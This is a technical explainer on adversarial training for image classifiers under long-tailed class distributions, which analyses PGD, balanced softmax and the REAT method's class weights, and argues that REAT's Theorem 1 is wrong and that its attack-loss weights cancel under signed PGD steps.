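# Re-weighted adversarial example generation for long-tailed adversarial training

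## Why does adversarial training protect rare classes poorly?

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each image in whatever way most misleads the classifier at that moment, and the classifier learns from the altered image together with its correct label. Researchers developed the method almost entirely on datasets with the same number of images in every class. In most real collections, a few common classes supply most of the images, and adversarial training on such data defends those classes well but the rare ones poorly. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a practical risk because an attacker can deliberately target the rare classes, however few images they have.

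Some proposed fixes change how the adversarial images are generated. They weight the classes differently in the attack, or allow larger changes to images from rare classes, so that the classifier trains on a more balanced set.

### The attack and the training loop

For an input image $x$, a classifier with $C$ classes computes a number $z_i$, called a logit, for each class $i$ and predicts the class with the largest logit. In most networks the last layer computes $z_i = W_i^T f(x) + b_i$, where $f(x)$ is the feature vector from the earlier layers, $W_i$ is a weight vector for class $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$ for an image whose true class is $y$, so it is small when the classifier gives the true class a high probability.

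An adversarial example is an input with a small, bounded perturbation that makes the model err. The bound, or perturbation budget, is usually $\epsilon = 8/255$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. People hardly notice such a change. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of adversarial robustness on imbalanced data. It reports that a large network trained in the ordinary way, without a defense, had 77.16% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% on perturbed ones.

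Adversarial training builds the attack into the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\ell$ the loss. The inner maximisation searches within the budget for the perturbation that most increases the loss on each image. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two steps. For each batch, it attacks the images with the model held fixed, then updates the model once on the perturbed images.

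The attack and training steps can use different losses. Wu and colleagues use separate symbols for the attack loss, which the attack maximises, and the training loss, which training minimises. Standard adversarial training uses cross-entropy for both.

The usual algorithm for the inner step is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes the gradient of the attack loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has left the budget, the algorithm pulls it back to the edge. Then it repeats:

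$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon \left( x^{(s)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x\, \ell(x^{(s)}, y; \theta) \right)$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the pulling back. With the common step of 2/255, a pixel that starts from its original value reaches the edge of the budget after four moves in one direction, so later steps mostly revise the directions of earlier ones. Training typically takes ten steps per image, which is the setting in Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, and in Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*. Wu and colleagues used five. Each step needs its own pass forward and backward through the network, so ten-step training costs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

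### Long-tailed data

A long-tailed dataset is one in which a few head classes hold most of the examples and a string of tail classes hold few. Experimenters usually make one by thinning out a balanced dataset. The standard case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each; its thinned version goes by the name CIFAR-10-LT. With the classes in order from most to least frequent, class $i$ keeps

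$$N_i = N \cdot K^{-\frac{i-1}{C-1}}$$

images, where $N$ is the original class size and $K$ is the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. At $K = 50$, the most common setting, the ten classes hold about 5,000, 3,237, 2,096, 1,357, 879, 569, 368, 239, 154 and 100 images, some 14,000 in all against the original 50,000. Airplanes come first and trucks last. The test set stays balanced, so airplanes make up 36% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while trucks go from 0.7% to 10%.

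That mismatch already explains a good part of the trouble, before any question about the attack arises. The outer step minimises an average over training images, and a truck contributes to that average one fiftieth as often as an airplane. Zhang and colleagues call this a skewed training objective. They write the difference between the risk on balanced data and the risk that training actually minimises as

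$$\sum_{i=2}^{C} \left( \tfrac{1}{C} - P(y_i) \right) \left( R(y_i) - R(y_1) \right)$$

where $P(y_i)$ is the share of class $i$ in the training set, $R(y_i)$ is the expected loss on adversarial examples of class $i$, and class 1 is the most frequent. For trucks at ratio 50 the first bracket is about 0.093, so almost the whole of their shortfall against airplanes goes uncounted during training and then counts in full at test time.

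### How large the gap is

Papers on this topic commonly report clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly when an attack perturbs the images. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack is specified. Most papers report it for PGD with 20 steps and for AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of different attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune.

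AutoAttack is especially important here because some remedies for class imbalance happen to break PGD. Wu and colleagues showed that if a method multiplies all the logits by a large constant, the predictions stay the same, but the softmax probability of the predicted class approaches 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then approaches zero on correctly classified images, which leaves PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Shrinking the logits also weakens PGD, because all the probabilities drift towards $1/C$ and the attack no longer targets the classes most easily confused with the true one. In their tests, a method that rescales the classifier's weights by class size scored 39.05% under PGD, compared with 29.30% for plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the two scored 28.23% and 28.15%, so the gain fell from almost ten points to less than 0.1.

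Zhang and colleagues report some of the clearest figures for plain adversarial training, from a wide residual network (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10-LT under 20-step PGD. The first four columns below are theirs. The last is calculated from them, since the test set has the same number of images in each class.

| Imbalance ratio | Clean, all ten classes | Clean, rarest eight | Robust, all ten classes | Robust, rarest eight | Robust, two largest |
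|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.31% | 68.88% | 35.07% | 24.45% | about 78% |
| 100 | 51.01% | 40.45% | 25.18% | 10.87% | about 82% |

The model at ratio 100 has an overall robust accuracy of 25.18%, but it resists the attack on roughly four out of five airplanes and automobiles and on only about one in nine images from the other classes. The two largest classes do slightly better at ratio 100 than at ratio 10, although automobiles have fewer training images at ratio 100. Wu and colleagues similarly found that their head classes were more robust after long-tailed training than after training on the full balanced dataset, and they attributed this to the model's prediction bias. It is harder to change the prediction of a classifier that predicts "airplane" by default, so part of the apparent robustness of the head classes comes from the same bias that makes the tail classes less robust.

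Adversarial training also nearly always reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and Wu and colleagues found that on long-tailed data the drop is largest for the rare classes.

Papers define the tail differently, so a tail accuracy of 20% in one and 25% in another doesn't show which method is better. Li and colleagues divide the classes roughly into thirds, and their formula makes the last four classes of CIFAR-10-LT the tail, with 368 images down to 100 at an imbalance ratio of 50. Zhang and colleagues count the 80% of classes with the fewest images, which is the last eight. Birds, with about 2,096 images, are therefore in the head for Li and colleagues but in the tail for Zhang and colleagues. Yue and colleagues refer to the last five classes as the tail.

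Some of the gap in the table would exist without any imbalance, because the tail includes classes that are less robust even when the training data is balanced. On balanced CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found clearly lower robust accuracy for birds, cats and deer (the third, fourth and fifth classes), whose images overlap more with those of other classes in the network's feature space. All three are among the eight classes in Zhang and colleagues' tail. Yue and colleagues found that cats were also the least robust class on long-tailed CIFAR-10, although cats have over thirteen times as many training images as trucks.

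### Too few images, or too uneven a set?

Removing images to make a dataset long-tailed also shrinks it, and adversarial training needs a lot of data. Li and colleagues separated the effect of imbalance from the effect of size by building balanced sets with the same total number of images as each long-tailed set. At an imbalance ratio of 10 (about 20,400 images), a ResNet-18 reached 41.50% accuracy under AutoAttack on the balanced set and 38.81% on the long-tailed one. At a ratio of 100 (about 12,400 images), it reached 37.24% and 28.60%. Removing 8,000 images therefore lowered accuracy by 4.3 points when the classes stayed equal and by 10.2 points when they became more unequal. The long-tailed runs did worse even though they used a training loss designed for imbalance, which the balanced runs did not use.

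Li and colleagues conclude that imbalance does more harm than shortage of data. This seems right for the dataset as a whole, but the two effects are hard to separate for any single class. At ratio 100, the small balanced set has about 1,240 truck images, while the long-tailed set has 50. Changing the attack cannot supply the missing images, which limits what such methods can achieve.

### The feedback between model and attack

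Adversarial examples come from the model being trained, so they inherit its biases. If the model favours the head classes, the easiest way to make it misclassify an image of a truck, a rare class, is to push the image towards "airplane", a common one. The model then trains on these examples, which affects the next round of attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that this dependence between model updates and attacks makes the imbalance worse, and that earlier methods for long-tailed data overlooked it. They therefore propose changing the attack.

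Li and colleagues ran PGD-based adversarial training on a ResNet-18, once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-10-LT, and recorded which class the model assigned to each adversarial example as training went on. On the balanced dataset, the predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes. On the long-tailed dataset, the model assigned most of the adversarial examples to head classes. They show this in a bar chart beside the distribution of true labels, without giving numbers, and say it happened whatever the class of the original image.

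A gradient formula that Wu and colleagues derived for a different purpose shows why one should expect this. For a linear last layer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_{f(x)}\, \ell = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,(W_i - W_y)$$

The attack therefore moves the features away from the true class and towards every wrong class at once, each in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model assigns an image of a truck a 30% probability of being an airplane and 1% of being a ship. The airplane term then has thirty times the weight of the ship term. A model trained on 5,000 airplanes and 154 ships will often assign probabilities like these. Wu and colleagues also found that the weight vectors $W_i$ tend to be shorter for rarer classes, which biases the sum further towards common classes.

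The skew is real and its origin is fairly clear, but how much it matters is much less clear. Raw counts of predicted labels overstate the skew, because the three largest classes hold about 74% of the training images at ratio 50, and every failed attack on an airplane adds to the "airplane" count. A more serious doubt is whether the skewed attacks weaken the tail classes. When the attack pushes a truck towards "airplane", the example is still labelled "truck", and training on it moves the boundary in the trucks' favour. Trucks may do poorly simply because they have 100 such examples, while airplanes have 5,000 that move it the other way. The measurement by Li and colleagues is consistent with skewed attacks causing weak tail classes, but also with uneven class sizes causing both.

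Zhang and colleagues offer some support from two-dimensional projections of adversarial examples. In their plots, examples from rare classes cluster more tightly when the model is more biased towards the head, so the model trains on less varied examples in the classes where it already has the least data. The plots are only suggestive, because such projections distort distances.

Li and colleagues describe a second symptom, in which head classes spread out in the model's feature space and squeeze the tail classes into a smaller region. Their method, Re-balancing Adversarial Training (REAT), addresses the first symptom with class weights in the attack loss and the second with a penalty on the features. Zhang and colleagues' method, RobustLT, gives rarer classes a larger perturbation budget.

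### Balanced softmax

Both methods build on a remedy that works on the training loss. Balanced softmax adds the logarithm of each class's size to its logit before computing the cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{BS}} = -\log \frac{n_y^{\tau}\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i^{\tau}\, e^{z_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of training images in class $i$, and $\tau$ is a strength setting, normally 1. Take a truck for which the model gives "truck" and "airplane" equal logits, and ignore the other classes. Ordinary cross-entropy treats this as an even bet, with a loss of 0.69. Balanced softmax multiplies the airplane term by 5,000 and the truck term by 100, so the truck's probability drops to 2% and the loss rises to 3.9. To get back to an even bet, training has to lift the truck logit 3.9 above the airplane logit. At test time the class sizes drop out of the formula and the model predicts from the raw logits.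 Because the added terms accounted for class frequency during training, the logits themselves no longer have to.

The effect under adversarial training is large. Wu and colleagues compared more than a dozen techniques for imbalanced data, and the one that adds this class-size term to the logits in training had the best clean accuracy (74.46%, against 62.33% for plain adversarial training) and the best accuracy under AutoAttack (30.55% against 28.15%). Their own method, RoBal, combined balanced softmax with three other components. Yue and colleagues tested RoBal's components and found that adversarial training with balanced softmax alone reached 70.21% clean accuracy and 29.48% under AutoAttack, against 70.34% and 29.54% for the full method, with a little over half the training time and memory. Plain adversarial training in the same setting reached 54.91% and 26.75%. Li and colleagues compared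 balanced softmax with three other losses for imbalanced data, and it again performed best, with 66.99% clean accuracy, while none of the others exceeded 56%.

More elaborate forms of adversarial training developed for balanced data have not matched the simple change of adding balanced softmax. Li and colleagues found that four of them did worse than plain PGD training on CIFAR-10-LT. These four use TRADES, MART and AWP (which perturbs the model's weights as well as its inputs), alone or in combination. Yue and colleagues instead found that all three techniques beat plain training under AutoAttack, scoring 26.41% (TRADES), 27.73% (MART) and 29.53% (AWP) against 25.76%. Adding balanced softmax to plain training gave them 31.78%, which helps explain why nearly everyone who works on the problem now starts from balanced softmax.

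Training losses that even out the logits across classes improve clean accuracy far more than robustness. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, the gain was 15.3 points on clean images and 2.7 points under AutoAttack. The attack loss is still plain cross-entropy on the raw logits. A model with more even logits should lead to attacks spread more evenly across classes, and Li and colleagues agree that these training losses spread the adversarial examples more widely. But they argue that the correction is only partial, because the training set still has too few tail images and too few adversarial examples that the model classifies as tail classes.

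## How does the re-balanced attack loss choose its class weights?

REAT's attack loss, the Re-Balancing Loss (RBL), multiplies the cross-entropy on each image by a weight for its class, large for rare classes and small for common ones. After every epoch (one pass through the training set), the algorithm recomputes the weights from the labels the model gave that epoch's adversarial examples. Li and colleagues adapted the formula from earlier work on non-adversarial training, which applied the weights to the training loss.

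### The effective number of samples

The simplest scheme weights each class by the inverse of its frequency. At an imbalance ratio of 50, each truck counts fifty times as much as each airplane. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, point out that this scheme had worked poorly on large real-world datasets, so researchers had turned to a milder weight, the inverse square root of the class size. That would give a truck about seven times the weight of an airplane. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, write that inverse-frequency weights harm performance on the frequent classes, and that re-weighting tends to make deep models hard to optimise when the imbalance is extreme.

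The square root was only a rule of thumb, and Cui and colleagues wanted a justified weight. They reasoned that images of one class resemble each other, so a model should learn less from the 5,000th airplane image than from the 50th. They represent all possible images of a class as a region of volume $N$, and each training image as a patch of volume 1 inside it. The effective number $E_n$ is the expected total volume covered by $n$ randomly drawn patches. Partial overlaps would make this very hard to calculate, so Cui and colleagues assume that each new patch falls either wholly inside the part already covered or wholly outside it.

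The derivation then takes a few lines. After $n-1$ images, the covered volume is $E_{n-1}$ on average. The next image falls inside it with probability $E_{n-1}/N$ and adds nothing. Otherwise it adds 1. So

$$E_n = E_{n-1} + \left(1 - \frac{E_{n-1}}{N}\right) = 1 + \beta E_{n-1}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The first image covers a volume of exactly 1. Applying the rule again and again from there gives a geometric series:

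$$E_n = 1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}$$

The $j$-th image contributes $\beta^{j-1}$, a little less than the one before it, and the total never passes $1/(1-\beta) = N$ however many images there are.

Cui and colleagues weight each class in proportion to $1/E_n$. At $\beta = 0$ the region has room for a single patch, every image after the first is redundant, and $E_n = 1$ for every class, so all classes get the same weight. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the region becomes so large that patches almost never overlap. $E_n$ then approaches $n$, and the weights approach inverse frequency. The values in between give a compromise, as these figures for a class of 5,000 images and a class of 100 show (calculated from the formula):

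| $\beta$ | Volume $N$ | $E$ for 5,000 images | $E$ for 100 images | Weight of the rare class relative to the common one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 63.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 993 | 95.2 | 10.4 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 3,935 | 99.5 | 39.5 |
| close to 1 | very large | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |

Cui and colleagues interpret $N$ as the number of distinct prototypes in a class. Near-duplicates count as one prototype, and so do the cropped or mirrored copies of an image made for training. In principle $N$ differs between classes, but they see no practical way to find a good value for each one, so they use a single $\beta$ for the whole dataset. They then scale the $C$ class weights to add up to $C$.

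### From training images to adversarial examples

Li and colleagues keep this formula and change what goes into it. The adversarial examples differ from one epoch to the next because the model differs, so they treat each epoch's examples as new samples. In REAT, $n_i$ is the number of adversarial examples that the model assigned to class $i$ in the previous epoch, whatever their true class. Each class also has its own $\beta_i = (N_i - 1)/N_i$, where $N_i$ is the number of training images in the class. The effective number and the weight are then

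$$E_i = \frac{1-\beta_i^{\,n_i}}{1-\beta_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{C}{E_i \sum_{j=1}^{C} 1/E_j}$$

and the attack maximises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RBL}}(x+\delta, y) = -\,w_y \log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the logits are those of the perturbed image. Whether such a multiplier changes the perturbation that PGD finds is a separate matter from how large the multiplier is.

For all but the smallest classes, $E_i$ is close to $N_i(1 - e^{-n_i/N_i})$. It is therefore close to $n_i$ when the model assigns few adversarial examples to the class, and levels off at $N_i$ as that number grows. As a result, the weight of a class is roughly inversely proportional to its number of predictions or its number of training images, whichever is smaller.

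For Cui and colleagues, $N$ describes how varied a class is, whereas REAT's $N_i$ is the number of training images in the class. Deleting 4,900 of 5,000 truck photographs does not make trucks less varied, but it reduces $N_i$ from 5,000 to 100. Using the image count would be easier to defend if the formula counted only adversarial examples made from truck images, since each example stays within 8/255 of its source image and 100 images therefore supply only 100 small neighbourhoods. But the formula counts examples that the model labels "truck", and these may come from images of any class. The derivation also assumes random draws that can land in the same place twice, while the attack visits every training image exactly once per epoch. The effective number in REAT is therefore better treated as a heuristic that borrows the form of the original formula than as a measurement of how much adversarial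 examples overlap between epochs, which would have to be determined by experiment.

The algorithm also counts adversarial examples by predicted label but applies the weights by true label. Suppose the model labels many examples "airplane". Some are airplanes on which the attack failed, and others are trucks or ships on which it succeeded. Both kinds lower the weight on the attack against airplane images, although only the trucks and ships show the skew that REAT is supposed to correct. *Score-balanced Loss for Multi-aspect Pronunciation Assessment* (2023), on the automatic grading of spoken language, avoids this mismatch. Its loss applies a weight to whichever score the model predicts, based on how many training samples have that score, to reward the model for predicting rare scores.

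### The training loop

Li and colleagues train for 80 epochs in batches of 128 images. At an imbalance ratio of 50, an average batch contains about 46 airplanes and one truck. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Before the first epoch there are no predictions to count, so set $n_i = N_i$ for every class and compute the weights.
2. For each batch, hold the model fixed and run ten PGD steps that maximise RBL.
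3. Record which class the model assigns to each of the resulting adversarial examples.
4. Update the model's parameters on these examples, using a training loss designed for imbalanced data (normally balanced softmax) plus the feature penalty TAIL.
5. At the end of the epoch, put the recorded counts in place of $n_i$, recompute the weights and start again from step 2.

The weights thus stay constant within an epoch and always lag one epoch behind the model. Everything else in the attack is standard. Li and colleagues built on PGD training partly because the model did not converge when they put balanced softmax into the alternatives, TRADES and MART. They suggest that the gradients of balanced softmax conflict with those of another term in these methods that measures the divergence between two probability distributions.

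TAIL addresses the crowding of rare classes in feature space. It converts each example's features into a probability distribution, then compares every tail-class example in a batch with every other example. The penalty falls when examples of different classes have more distinct features and when examples of the same tail class have more similar ones. TAIL weights each pair by the sum of its two class weights, so pairs of tail examples matter most. At ratio 50, an average batch contains only about eight images from the four tail classes, and the penalty is zero when a batch contains none. TAIL is used only in the training loss, not to generate the adversarial examples.

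### A worked example

In the first epoch on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50, $n_i = N_i$, so $E_i$ is about $N_i(1 - 1/e)$, or 63% of the class size, for every class. This shared factor cancels when the weights are scaled, which leaves them very nearly proportional to inverse class frequency. Airplanes get a weight of 0.07 and trucks 3.57, a ratio of almost exactly 50. REAT therefore starts with roughly the weights that Cui and colleagues introduced the effective number to avoid, but the evidence against those weights comes from training losses and may not apply to an attack loss.

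For the second epoch, the algorithm needs to know how many times each label was predicted. The counts below are invented for illustration. They add up to the size of the training set, and most of the predictions are for the largest class. The weights are calculated from these counts using the formula.

| Class | Training images | Weight in epoch 1 | Adversarial examples assigned to the class (invented) | Effective number | Weight in epoch 2 |
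|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 5,000 | 0.07 | 8,000 | 3,991 | 0.012 |
| Automobile | 3,237 | 0.11 | 3,400 | 2,105 | 0.022 |
| Bird | 2,096 | 0.17 | 1,300 | 969 | 0.048 |
| Cat | 1,357 | 0.26 | 700 | 547 | 0.084 |
| Deer | 879 | 0.41 | 300 | 254 | 0.18 |
| Dog | 569 | 0.63 | 150 | 132 | 0.35 |
| Frog | 368 | 0.97 | 80 | 72 | 0.64 |
| Horse | 239 | 1.49 | 40 | 37 | 1.25 |
| Ship | 154 | 2.32 | 19 | 18 | 2.58 |
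| Truck | 100 | 3.57 | 10 | 9.6 | 4.83 |

The update moves the weights in the intended direction, and a truck now has over 400 times the weight of an airplane. Most of this change comes from the trucks, whose effective number falls from 63 to 9.6. The airplanes' effective number rises only from 3,161 to 3,991, because it has begun to level off. The weights must still add up to 10, so as ships and trucks gain weight, every other class loses it. Frogs and horses lose weight even though Li and colleagues count both among the tail classes and the model assigned far fewer adversarial examples to these classes than they have training examples.

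Small counts also make the weights unstable. If the model had labelled one adversarial example "truck" instead of ten, the weight for trucks would be about 9.0, leaving a total of 1.0 for the other nine classes. With no such examples, the effective number is zero and the formula divides by zero, so any implementation needs a safeguard.

The class weights would differ even if the model's predictions were perfectly balanced. If the model assigned 1,400 adversarial examples to each class, the effective number would be about 1,221 for airplanes but at most 100 for trucks, so a truck would still get twelve times the weight of an airplane. Cui and colleagues use a single $\beta$ for all classes, which would give equal weights for equal counts. REAT's weights therefore respond to the model's predictions, but they always strongly favor classes with few training images.

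### Theorem 1

Li and colleagues also motivate the method theoretically. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the robust risk, the expected error rate under attack. They conclude from it that the label distribution of the adversarial examples and the model's features can be key to reducing that risk. RBL addresses the label distribution, and TAIL addresses the features.

Among the training images of class $i$, let $a_i$ be the number that the model misclassifies without any attack, and $b_i$ the number whose predicted label an attack within the budget can change. The theorem assumes that a class with more training images has a lower robust risk. It then states that

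$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} \ge \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} (a_i + b_i)$$

Both $a_i$ and $b_i$ are counts of images, not rates. An error rate cannot exceed 1, but with ten classes the right-hand side does so once the counts total eleven out of about 14,000 images. The obvious fix is to divide both by $N_i$, the number of training images in the class.

The bound also counts some errors twice. If the model mistakes a cat for a dog, that image is already one robust error. If an attack can change the prediction from "dog" to "frog", or even to the correct answer, "cat", the same image counts again in $b_i$. To avoid this, $b_i$ should include only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack.

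After both repairs, the sum in brackets is simply $r_i$, the robust error rate of class $i$. With $p_i$ for the share of class $i$ in the data, the theorem becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i\, r_i \;\ge\; \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} r_i$$

A small example refutes the theorem. Suppose one class has 90% of the data and a robust error rate of 0.2, and the other has 10% and a robust error rate of 0.8. The larger class has the lower risk, so the theorem's assumption holds. The robust risk is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$. The right-hand side is $(0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5$, and counting errors twice could only raise it.

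The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which cites a "Chebyshev inequality". The relevant result is Chebyshev's sum inequality, where the left side is at least as large as the right if $p_i$ and $r_i$ rise together, and at most as large if one rises while the other falls. The theorem assumes that the risk falls as the class size rises, so the correct sign is $\le$.

Both sides can be read more charitably as weighted counts, since Li and colleagues also leave out the division by class size when they define the risk in the proof. If the two classes in the example have 9,000 and 1,000 images, the model makes 1,800 and 800 errors on them. The left side is then $0.9 \times 1{,}800 + 0.1 \times 800 = 1{,}700$ and the right side is 1,300, so the inequality holds. But it holds because the larger class has more errors in total, which is the reverse of what the theorem assumes, and it no longer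 bounds an error rate. The full proof in the paper's appendix contains all of these faults, so they are not errors in copying the theorem statement.

Even a correct lower bound would have been a weak motivation, because reducing a lower bound on the risk does not necessarily reduce the risk. The corrected inequality is more useful because, under the theorem's assumption, it makes the robust error rate on a balanced test set an upper bound on the error rate on the long-tailed training distribution. A method that reduces the average error across classes, with each class counted equally, therefore also limits the error on the original distribution. In the example, the two error rates differ by 0.24, which matches the formula Zhang and colleagues give for the skewed training objective: $(0.5 - 0.1) \times (0.8 - 0.2)$.

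This supports paying equal attention to every class, which balanced softmax already aims to do, but not the particular idea behind RBL. No version of the inequality has a term for which wrong class the model predicts. A truck misclassified as an airplane counts the same as one misclassified as a ship, so nothing in the mathematics implies that spreading the predicted labels more evenly would lower the risk. The case for doing so rests on the skew that Li and colleagues measured in those labels, the argument that a biased model generates biased attacks, and their experiments, in which RBL's weights gave better robustness than effective-number weights computed from the true labels.

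## Does a class weight on the attack loss change the attack?

According to the published equations, it does not. RBL multiplies the cross-entropy on each image by a positive weight $w_y$, so any perturbation that maximises $\ell$ within the budget also maximises $w_y\,\ell$. This holds whether $w_y$ is 0.07, the first-epoch weight for airplanes, or 3.57, the weight for trucks.

*Adversarial Training Over Long-Tailed Distribution* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2023), an earlier version of the paper on REAT, gives the loss as $-w_i \log (e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j})$, with the same index on the weight and the logit. It describes the logarithm as the original loss for generating adversarial examples, so $i$ must be the true class.

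### What happens in a PGD step

PGD takes ten steps and need not reach the exact maximum, so its steps need a separate check. The weight is a constant during the attack, because the algorithm only recomputes it at the end of an epoch. The gradient of the weighted loss is therefore the plain gradient times the weight, and

$$\mathrm{sign}\left(w_y \nabla_x \ell\right) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell\right) \quad \text{for any } w_y > 0$$

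Suppose the gradient at three pixels is 0.003, −0.02 and 0.0001. A weight of 3.57 changes these to about 0.011, −0.071 and 0.0004. With or without the weight, the first and third pixels go up by 2/255 and the second goes down by 2/255, so both attacks reach the same image after one step. Their gradients there again differ only by the factor $w_y$, so they take the same second step, and so on through all ten. If PGD begins from a random point in the budget, both attacks must start from the same point for this to hold.

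The PGD update includes the sign, and *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) credits this update to Madry and colleagues. Li and colleagues cite the same source for their attack. *WITCHcraft* (2019), a paper on PGD with random step sizes, says the advantage of signed steps over raw gradients had "puzzled the robustness community".

Attacking a whole batch at once makes no difference as long as the network processes each image independently. The batch loss is then a sum with one term per image, and each image's pixels affect only that image's term. Dividing the sum by the batch size, or by the total of the weights, multiplies each term by another positive factor.

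The argument also covers attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The usual step is $\alpha\, g / \|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient, so a weight on $g$ cancels. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) quotes a more general result, which treats the loss as linear near the image. For a budget of size $\epsilon$ in any $\ell_p$ norm, the best perturbation is $\epsilon$ times a unit vector that depends only on the gradient's direction, and the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length (measured in the dual norm). A class weight therefore multiplies the rise in the loss but does not change the perturbation.

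The RBL weights enter only REAT's attack. The training loss is balanced softmax plus the feature penalty TAIL, whose own class weights, $\sqrt{\sum_j N_j / N_i}$, depend only on class sizes and stay fixed. Suppose two runs start from the same initial network and use the same random numbers, but one uses RBL in the attack and the other uses plain cross-entropy. The first batch yields the same adversarial examples in both runs and hence the same model update, and so does every later batch. In exact arithmetic, and leaving aside a complication from batch normalisation, the two runs end with the same classifier.

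### Why the same weight works in the training loss

Class weights matter in the outer step, which updates the model's parameters. The algorithm sums the gradients of all the images in the batch to make one update, and weights change the direction of that sum. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* uses weights in this step, giving more weight to adversarial examples whose original images lie close to the decision boundary. In the inner step, which generates the adversarial examples, each image has its own perturbation, so there is no trade-off between images.

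The earlier *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (2020) also ran PGD on weighted losses, with a separate scaling factor for each example. But it minimised a weighted risk as well, so its weights could influence the model through the outer step even if they didn't change any perturbation. RBL's weights can influence the model only by changing the perturbations.

Even if the attack did respond to the size of the loss, RBL's weights would not make it prefer one wrong class over another. RBL takes each image's weight from its true class, so a truck has the same weight whether the attack turns it into an airplane or a ship. To make the attack prefer the ship, the loss would have to treat the two outcomes differently.

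The obvious fix is to weight each image by the class the model predicts for its perturbed version. This changes the maximum of the loss, because the weight is larger in some regions around the image than in others. But PGD would still take the same steps, because the weight is constant between decision boundaries and taking the sign of the gradient still removes it. A smooth weight, such as the average of the class weights under the model's predicted probabilities, would change the steps because it has its own gradient.

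### Where a multiplier could still have an effect

All of this follows from the printed equations, and the program that produced the published results may differ from them. Li and colleagues have released their code, but the repository's instructions list options for the network, the dataset and the imbalance ratio and none for the attack loss, so they don't show what the attack computes. Some implementation details could make the weights affect the attack.

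The most likely one is batch normalisation. Networks such as ResNet-18 contain layers that rescale each feature by its mean and variance. In training mode these statistics come from the current batch, so changing one image slightly changes the features of all the others. The gradient for image $j$ then contains terms from the rest of the batch:

$$\nabla_{x_j} \sum_k w_{y_k} \ell_k = w_{y_j} \nabla_{x_j} \ell_j + \sum_{k \ne j} w_{y_k} \nabla_{x_j} \ell_k$$

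The weights no longer form a common factor, so they can change the signs of the gradient. As a crude estimate, assume that in a batch of 128, each image affects another image's loss 1/128 as strongly as its own. Without weights, a single truck's loss contributes less than 1% as much to an airplane's gradient as the airplane's own loss does. With first-epoch weights, it contributes about 40% as much, because the truck's loss counts 51 times as much as the airplane's. The attack would then alter airplanes partly to raise the loss on trucks.

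That effect would be real, but it would differ from the one intended for REAT because it would not favour rare classes as the outcome of the attack. It might also weaken the attack on airplanes, because their perturbations would be partly used to attack other images. In evaluation mode, the layers use fixed statistics, so the extra terms are zero and the weights cancel. Li and colleagues do not state which mode their attack uses.

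Attacks that use raw gradients are another exception. *Equal Improvability* (2022), a paper on fairness in classification, uses a PGD step that adds the gradient times a step size, without taking the sign. In such an attack, a class weight acts as a class-specific step size. With REAT's first-epoch weights, a step would move a truck image 51 times as far as an airplane image with the same gradient. Many truck pixels might reach the perturbation limit immediately, while airplane images might never reach it.

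If the attack's steps scaled with the gradient, the class weights would make it stronger on trucks and weaker on airplanes, since *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) derives, for a network with one hidden layer, that a step raises the loss more when it changes the perturbation more. The perturbations could also take different paths, because later gradients would be computed at different points. But the weights would still not direct the attack toward any particular wrong class. Li and colleagues specify a "step length" of 2/255 in each iteration, which fits signed steps, so the steps probably don't scale with the gradient.

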